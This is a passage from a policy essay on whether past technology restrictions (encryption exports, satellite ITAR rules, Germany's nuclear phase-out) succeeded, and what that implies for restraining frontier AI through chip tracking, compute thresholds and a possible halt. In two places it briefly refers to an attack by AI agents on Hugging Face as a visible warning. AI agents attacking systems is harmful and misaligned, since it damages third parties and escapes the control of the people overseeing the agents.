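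Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption programs. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. An industry campaign group, Americans for Computer Privacy, helped pay for the survey, but anyone could check its list of named products.

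The survey is good evidence that foreigners could get strong encryption without American companies, but weaker evidence that the controls created the competition. The researchers didn't recount American products, which they expected had also increased, and the growth of the internet was raising demand everywhere. A count of products also doesn't measure how many people used each one. A government study in 1996 had found that American software still dominated world markets.

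The German company Brokat did profit from the controls. It sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A 1998 report by a federal advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, said Brokat had scarcely existed four years earlier and now had half the European market. But Brokat's success also shows the controls had some effect, because the browsers most people used abroad still had weak encryption.

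The government announced a change of policy on September 16, 1999, and published new rules on January 14, 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the new rules required companies to submit products for review before selling them and to report exports afterward. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". By 2002, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), only codebreaking tools and products that let buyers insert their own encryption still needed licenses.

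George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says that Hoffman's survey "arguably" led to the change. Officials also faced bills in Congress to loosen the rules and free-speech lawsuits against them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes. By 2016, encryption was available for sale or free download all over the world, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

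So the inevitability argument was right about anyone who went looking for strong encryption, presumably including the governments and criminals that worried officials most, but less right about everyone else. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption, which suggests that they had some effect. They probably left millions of ordinary users with weaker security for several years. An intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary traffic might count that as a success, but it was a poor result for people trying to bank online.

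### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese work out why this launch and an earlier one had failed, and the US government fined both companies heavily. Members of Congress feared that such help would improve China's missiles, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites from Commerce Department control back to the State Department's munitions list, starting in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* notes that the law also covered satellite parts.

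American manufacturers now had to follow the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. Critics said customers would go elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* described a study that attributed most of the $1.2 billion in revenue that California's satellite industry lost in 2000 to the controls. The decline raised fears that the United States would permanently lose its lead. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said, "This is market share that is permanently lost."

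The American share fell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) gives the official figures. The Space Review and Breaking Defense give quite different ones, partly because they cover different periods and kinds of business.

| Source | Earlier American share | Later American share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
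| The Space Review | 83% before 1999 | 50% |
| Los Angeles Times | 75% in 1999 | 45% in 2000 |
| Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts that needed a State Department license, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. When the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 3,780 organizations in the American space industry, 223 said export controls had encouraged foreign competitors to offer ITAR-free products. One supplier said European companies asked local firms to copy its designs, and that the copies competed with it in the United States. Another company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it couldn't tell whether the rules applied.

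Companies in that survey estimated that they lost $988 million to $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. An earlier study put the loss at $588 million a year for 2003 to 2006. These are companies' own guesses about sales that never happened, and many of those companies wanted looser rules.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that critics blamed the controls for too much. American companies dominated the market before 1996, although the State Department also controlled commercial satellites for most of that period. The fall in their share coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which helped bankrupt the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. By 2013, about two years after Reinsch called the loss permanent, the American share had risen to 69 percent, higher than before the law, even though satellites were still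 on the munitions list.

The most alarming early figures may also overstate the law's effect, because the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. If the study in the Los Angeles Times used such figures, much of the decline in 2000 came from orders placed before the law took effect. Via Satellite (2000) said the controls were clearly hurting manufacturers, but acknowledged that it might be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline they had caused.

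Hoffner's evidence shows only that the damage was temporary. A recession lowers the American share of sales only if it hits American manufacturers harder than others. Hoffner also grants that the share in 2013 might have been higher without the controls. His most damaging point is that a State Department investigation found the best-selling ITAR-free satellite model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some suppliers hadn't obtained export licenses. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over the business, abandoned its ITAR-free line by 2013.

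Even if the controls caused most of the decline, lost sales alone make this a jeopardy case. The law backfired only if China got more help with its missiles or the United States became weaker in some other way that mattered for security. The Space Review reports that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American rules after 1999 and chose European ones. Washington therefore lost some influence over those deals, including the right to post armed guards around an American satellite until its launch. But there is no good evidence that European companies gave China more help with rockets than Loral and Hughes allegedly had.

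Breaking Defense makes a better case for backfire by pointing out how much the American military depends on satellites. If the controls weakened the companies that build them, the law may have harmed the national security it was meant to protect. Any estimate of that harm depends on the same disputed market figures.

Commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. The reform removed much of the burden on trade with allies, but Congress insisted on keeping the ban on sales to China, which was aimed at the original danger. Hirschman expected governments to notice when a policy was doing harm and correct it, and in this case the correction took 15 years.

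### Germany's reactors

Germany's nuclear phase-out achieved its immediate aim when the last three reactors closed on April 15, 2023. Critics object that it caused too much air pollution.

Around 2000, a German government led by Social Democrats and Greens planned to close every nuclear reactor in the country by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the deadline into the 2030s, but after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it restored the 2022 deadline and closed eight of the seventeen reactors that year. The four companies that owned the reactors opposed the decision. Economists soon published forecasts, including one that predicted wholesale electricity prices would rise by 4 to 12 percent (cited in Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025, *Nuclear phase-out*).

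In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about power plants, electricity demand, weather and fuel prices. The model then predicted how much electricity each plant would have produced from 2010 to 2017 with and without the closures.

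The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Wholesale prices were 3.9 percent higher, close to the bottom of the forecast range.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated deaths by calculating how much extra pollution each plant emitted and applying earlier research on how such pollution affects health. They found that the phase-out caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued each life at $7.9 million, which put the cost of the deaths at $8.7 billion a year. Climate damage, higher operating costs and illness brought the total to about $12 billion a year.

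They compared this with the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste, which they put at $0.2 billion a year. Assuming that accidents and waste cost about ten times as much per unit of electricity as most studies estimate would raise the benefit only to $2 billion. They also estimated that closing the reactors about ten years early would cost some $250 billion by 2032, and that a disaster like Fukushima might cost $750 billion. The chance of such a disaster in Germany over the 21 years to 2032 would therefore have to be about one in three to justify the policy.

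That is far above any plausible estimate. One study they cite estimates a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average reactor, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years would be at most 1 percent.

The estimate of deaths is less certain than the conclusion. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths. That method counted only people living within 20 kilometers of a plant, so it probably missed some deaths. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), the published version of the study, puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, a range entirely below the original figure.

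Other estimates vary more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 deaths to the whole phase-out. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 19,200, but in its figures coal replaces 98 percent of the lost electricity, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that hard coal replaced only a little over half.

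Critics disagree with the study mainly about renewable energy. Wind, solar and hydroelectric power grew more than enough to replace the closed reactors, but Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains that the same growth could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. This is true only if the growth would have happened without the phase-out. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the phase-out sped up renewables, and rejects the charge that it raised emissions.

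Jarvis and colleagues tested this objection. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent after the phase-out decision, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. When they credited the phase-out with all of that increase, their estimate of its cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says that in data through 2019, coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear power, even after accounting for faster growth in renewables.

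Researchers have also compared Germany with a weighted average of other European countries that followed a similar path before 2011. Renuart and Li (2024), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, found that German nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 7 percent from 2010 to 2015, compared with 14 percent for the average. But in their best-fitting version, that average was about two thirds Sweden and one third France, neither of which relies much on coal. Loiacono and colleagues used a similar method for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and found that Germany's excess emissions had disappeared by 2023, as renewables grew.

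That result is good for the climate in the long run, but it doesn't undo the deaths in the meantime or show what Germany would have emitted in 2023 with both its reactors and its new wind farms. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the original study for a different reason. He told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have after it gives up fossil fuels. He may be right about energy policy, but the jeopardy argument depends on what happens in the years before fossil fuels disappear.

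In 2015, 81 percent of Germans still favored the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people notice a nuclear accident much more easily than deaths from air pollution, which nobody can trace to a particular power plant.

### What the cases have in common

These three cases were picked because they went badly, so they can't show how often restrictions fail, but they may show what to look for. The encryption and satellite rules tried to keep a technology from foreigners, as the chip export controls do now, which requires controlling the supply. Germany only had to close its own reactors, and it did. Its phase-out is therefore evidence against the inevitability argument, even though it is also the best evidence for the jeopardy argument.

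In each case people had a close substitute, whether a foreign encryption program, a European satellite or electricity from coal. But substitutes have also helped other restrictions hold. Embryo screening meets most of the medical need for embryo editing, nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary for the United States, and the 747 carried passengers who might have flown on supersonic airliners. A substitute undermines a restriction when it brings back the original danger, as foreign encryption did. Coal instead replaced the danger of a nuclear accident with a different danger.

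The encryption rules were harder to enforce because there were many suppliers. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products. Satellites had far fewer manufacturers, but a single French company could still offer customers a way around the rules, at least until investigators examined the components of its satellites. However, many laboratories could try to edit an embryo for a pregnancy, and many countries could start a biological weapons program, but few have. A company that moves abroad to edit embryos may well find another ban there. Other countries restricted encryption exports too, but the 1998 advisory committee thought the difference between their rules and America's was seriously harming American companies.

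The argument that cheap copying defeats restrictions applies only to encryption. Copying defeats a restriction most easily when the copy works for anyone who has it. Once PGP was on the internet, another copy cost almost nothing and worked immediately. Germs also copy themselves, but Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed. Embryo editing may be cheap as well, but it needs a clinic and a willing patient.

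Only the German policy led people to use an alternative, coal, that was already killing large numbers of people. Most of the cases where restraint held did not have this problem. The 747 burned far less fuel per seat than Concorde, and the United States had nuclear weapons whether or not it kept its biological ones. Germany could have avoided the problem by closing coal plants first and running its reactors until renewables could replace them.

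## How AI differs from the historical cases

Germany could close its seventeen reactors because it knew where they all were. Governments could find most of the world's AI computing power almost as easily, because it sits in a fairly small number of large data centers. They could not find every copy of a finished model, because a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. AI therefore has something in common with both the technologies that governments controlled easily and encryption, which spread despite the rules.

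| | Embryo editing | Biological weapons | Supersonic airliners | Strong encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Small so far | None | Far below forecasts | Large | Very large |
| Military value | None for decades | Low for countries with nuclear weapons | Little | High | High, perhaps decisive |
| Who can make it | Many clinics | Many governments | A few manufacturers | Hundreds of companies | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese |
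| Visibility | High for a business, low for one pregnancy | Low | Very high | Low | High for data centers, low for research |
| Ease of copying | Each case needs a clinic and a patient | Germs multiply, but weapons are hard to make | Very hard | Almost free | Training is hard, but copying a trained model is easy |
| Substitutes | Embryo screening, for most couples | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Ordinary jets | Foreign products | Existing models, for most customers |
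| Warning before severe harm | Partial, since tests can miss bad edits | Little | Yes, people hear the booms | Yes, agencies find messages they can't read | Uncertain |

A handful of technologies is too few to work out how much each of the seven features matters. The problem is worse for scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons alone, because they have only one case. Hatz adds that AI is changing so fast that the most useful comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

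### What AI is worth

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas listed conditions that seem to have helped people give up technologies in the past: development was slow, its returns were uncertain, no intermediate step was profitable, and either a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Teller's giant bomb met most of these conditions, since nobody could profit from a partly built bomb and only a government could order one. Maas thought the conditions were weaker or missing for AI.

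Maas was clearly right about profits along the way. AI companies sell each model while they work on the next, and the sums involved are growing very quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Maas's point about public aversion has held up less well. He made it in August 2022, before the open letter calling for a pause and before local opposition began to make American data centers harder to build.

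Two years before their Mechanize essay, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that few technologies, if any, had ever been able to raise economic output tenfold, so there is little historical evidence on whether governments can restrain one that could.

One of their models shows where such a large number might come from. Suppose AI can do nine tenths of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and people do the rest. People can then put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. The other nine tenths also stop limiting production, which raises output by another factor of ten, or a hundredfold in total, if tasks depend on one another as much as the model assumes. But if AI provides only nine times as much work on each task as people did, output rises at most about tenfold, and that could take decades. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth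 by the end of the century at about even.

The closest precedent they find is the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and tried to stop skilled workers from leaving. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans as futile. This is a good example of a valuable technology spreading despite controls, but England was trying to keep its machines from foreigners while using them as fast as it could at home. Its failure is better evidence about chip export controls than about a country slowing its own companies or two rivals slowing down together.

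Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has had patchy results, and less well than the regulation of nuclear power. They think governments will want AI about as much as some have wanted nuclear weapons. They accept that regulation may delay explosive growth but consider it unlikely to prevent it for several decades.

The value of AI also depends on what people could use instead. If training new models were limited, hospitals and software companies could keep using the old ones, which would be a good substitute at first. The old models would be a much worse substitute for an army that expected to face a rival with next year's model. Hospitals and companies would therefore probably accept a limit on training more readily than an army would, unless the army's rival accepted it too.

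### Chips and data centers

In one important way, AI is easier to restrain than most of the earlier technologies, because building a frontier model takes rare equipment. Almost any fertility clinic could try to edit an embryo, and hundreds of companies supplied encryption products. Carlsmith points out that the supply of the best AI chips, by contrast, depends on a few companies, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the chips' circuits.

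Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and only a handful of companies supply the special memory those chips need. New chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature, so he doesn't expect anyone to replace these factories soon. He thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than the ones companies have already sold.

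A few gaps could still matter a great deal. Smuggled chips leave no paperwork, and armies may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centers. Countries that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it starts. Peter Barnett stresses that the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If inspectors tracked 99 percent of ten million chips, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model, by his estimate of what training requires.

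AI also has few leading developers, so a domestic regulator would have only a few companies to watch. Peter Barnett thinks so few researchers can advance the frontier that people would notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. But a government wouldn't need to recruit them if AI systems could do the research themselves, and they already do much of it.

### Compute and algorithms

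Better algorithms are much harder to control than chips, because developing them doesn't require a large, conspicuous factory. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that one government could enforce limits on algorithm research at home, since governments already forbid some work on chemical and biological weapons. An agreement between rivals would be harder to enforce. He argues that the United States might become confident that China wasn't building new data centers and still not know whether a secret team was improving algorithms on chips that inspectors had missed. The Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons program, and a team working on algorithms could be far smaller.

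Limits on compute slow algorithmic progress, partly because some improvements work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A hidden laboratory with few chips would gain little from stealing such a technique. Davidson thinks this effect would barely slow the leading companies, but they, unlike the hidden laboratory, have plenty of chips.

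Legislators have mostly tried to regulate AI by the size of a single training run. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could enforce restrictions on runs above roughly 10^27 operations "for some time", because such large runs need so much equipment. Kaplan later disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which makes this less reassuring. Anthropic was advancing the frontier with less than a tenth of the computing needed to reach the 10^27 threshold.

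On the day Kaplan's figures came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that a threshold of 10^26, like California's, could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident because they relied on this threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

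Lowering the threshold tenfold would help, but at the rate of algorithmic progress Epoch AI estimates, better methods would offset the change in about 15 months. A fixed threshold in a law therefore goes out of date soon after companies learn to comply with it.

Another weakness of a limit on a company's largest training run is that the company could obey it and still have billions of dollars' worth of computing left for experiments. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 operations. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million, or half a percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Their estimate assumes fast, low-precision arithmetic, so the real cost could be several times higher, but even $200 million would be only 2 percent of that spending.

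A limit on all the computing a company uses for capabilities research would be much more restrictive. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies log every job their chips run, along with its hours and purpose. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error in the reported totals to about 6 percent, even if a company was trying hard to cheat. This approach would suit the few companies that governments already know about, but it would not affect undiscovered laboratories.

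Whether a hidden laboratory could build a dangerous model depends mainly on how much computing the first really dangerous model will take. In the discussion of backslashN's post, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were three times as efficient. On those figures, training an equally capable model would still take 10^26 operations. If only much stronger models are dangerous, governments have more time than Kaplan's figures suggest. Another commenter concluded that secret projects had become easier than the designers of one proposed international slowdown assumed, and that any pause would therefore have to be shorter. Both could be right, since a shorter pause may still be long enough to be useful.

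Over several decades, limits on compute look much weaker. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a human brain learns from far less data than today's models and runs on very little energy. Nothing in principle stops AI from matching this efficiency. If it did match it, inspecting data centers would no longer be enough.

### Copies of a finished model

Peter Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The best open models are about one terabyte. A published model can spread almost as easily as Phil Zimmermann's encryption program did, although people who download it still need expensive chips to run it.

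A country that gives up its nuclear weapons can at least show inspectors the uranium, but nobody knows how to prove to a foreign government that every copy of a dangerous AI model has been deleted. This is true even if the developer kept the model secret, because developers save many versions of a model during training, on many different chips.

AI chips differ from uranium in ways that undermine the comparison many proposals for AI treaties rely on. Hatz cites two objections from researchers who nevertheless favor controlling chips. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and uranium has no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy. Chip controls therefore work best before anyone has trained the dangerous model, whereas uranium controls still work after somebody has built a bomb, because the next bomb needs more uranium.

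### Whether people would see the danger in time

The FAA could measure how loud a sonic boom was before any airline bought a supersonic aircraft. AI companies test their models too, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. These capabilities matter most for recursive self-improvement.

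In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would be useful, but they would cover only the companies that choose to publish them, and companies with something to hide have the least reason to do so.

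AI has produced some visible warnings, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face. But Hatz notes that several scholars see no shared understanding of AI's danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Erdil and Besiroglu thought large and visible failures might scare people into regulating AI. Such a failure has to be bad enough to change minds and mild enough for people to act on it afterward. The bombing of Hiroshima was a catastrophe for the city, but it left governments able to negotiate.

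### AI projects that organizations dropped

Organizations sometimes abandon AI systems. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 of these cases, and legal concerns in about 40 percent. In 85 percent of the cases, the organization had already put the system into use.

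The database collects scandals, so it contains many systems that people objected to. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI. The respondents described 12 projects that their organizations had dropped and five more that they thought should have been dropped. Technical problems were a factor in 14 of the 17 cases and legal concerns in only one. Like old inventions, most abandoned AI projects seem to be dropped because they don't work well or cost too much.

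Some of the abandoned systems came back. Chappidi and Singh left out many cases because the system had only moved or changed. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued testing them in Pittsburgh, which is displacement on a small scale. HireVue kept its software for screening job applicants but removed the facial analysis, which looks more like redirection.

These cases show that people do sometimes stop AI projects. They are much weaker evidence about frontier models, because most of the systems were individual products that their owners could easily do without. The closest case to a frontier project in the survey was an organization's attempt to build its own large language model. The organization gave up partly because buying one was easier, so its decision did not reduce demand for AI.

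### The closing window

Peter Barnett thinks governments can still restrain AI but may lose that ability. He starts from a plan for a halt, in which countries would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that would make the size limit useless. Inspectors would check that rival countries were doing the same. People could keep using existing models. He then lists 15 developments that could make the plan unworkable and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

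| Difficulty of reversing | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms; training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Untracked chips; methods for training one model across many small sites; dependence on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Lobbying by AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspections |

In Peter Barnett's account, a halt is possible today but might become impossible after somebody publishes a dangerous model or chips spread too widely. The claim that nobody can stop AI could therefore be wrong in 2026 and right a few years later. This ties the inevitability argument to particular events, a connection it usually lacks.

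Classifying obstacles by whether they can be reversed also changes which ones look serious. People who call a slowdown unrealistic usually point to politics, as Senator Blumenthal did when he predicted that a pause wouldn't happen. Peter Barnett considers several political obstacles reversible because governments can change their minds, as the Soviet Union did about nuclear inspections. But a better algorithm can't be taken back once researchers everywhere know it. A government that waits for the politics to improve may lose the technical means of stopping AI in the meantime.

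Critics can't test this argument by waiting, just as they can't test the determinists' "eventually". Peter Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, and that people may recognize one only after passing it. He concludes that governments should act early. But if no one knows when it will be too late, the same argument supports acting now in any year. His 15 judgments about reversibility are also his own, and he doesn't estimate how likely each development is.

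His recommendations are more modest than a halt. He wants governments to track chips, develop ways to monitor their use, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and share information with rivals. He says these measures cost relatively little now and would make a halt possible later. Some have drawbacks that he doesn't dwell on. He suggests limiting sales of chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power over the internet and become more dependent on a few very large companies. He also wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production in a few places. American controls on chips may already have encouraged China to build more of its own supply chain, so controls on the equipment could eventually create the second supply chain they are meant to prevent.
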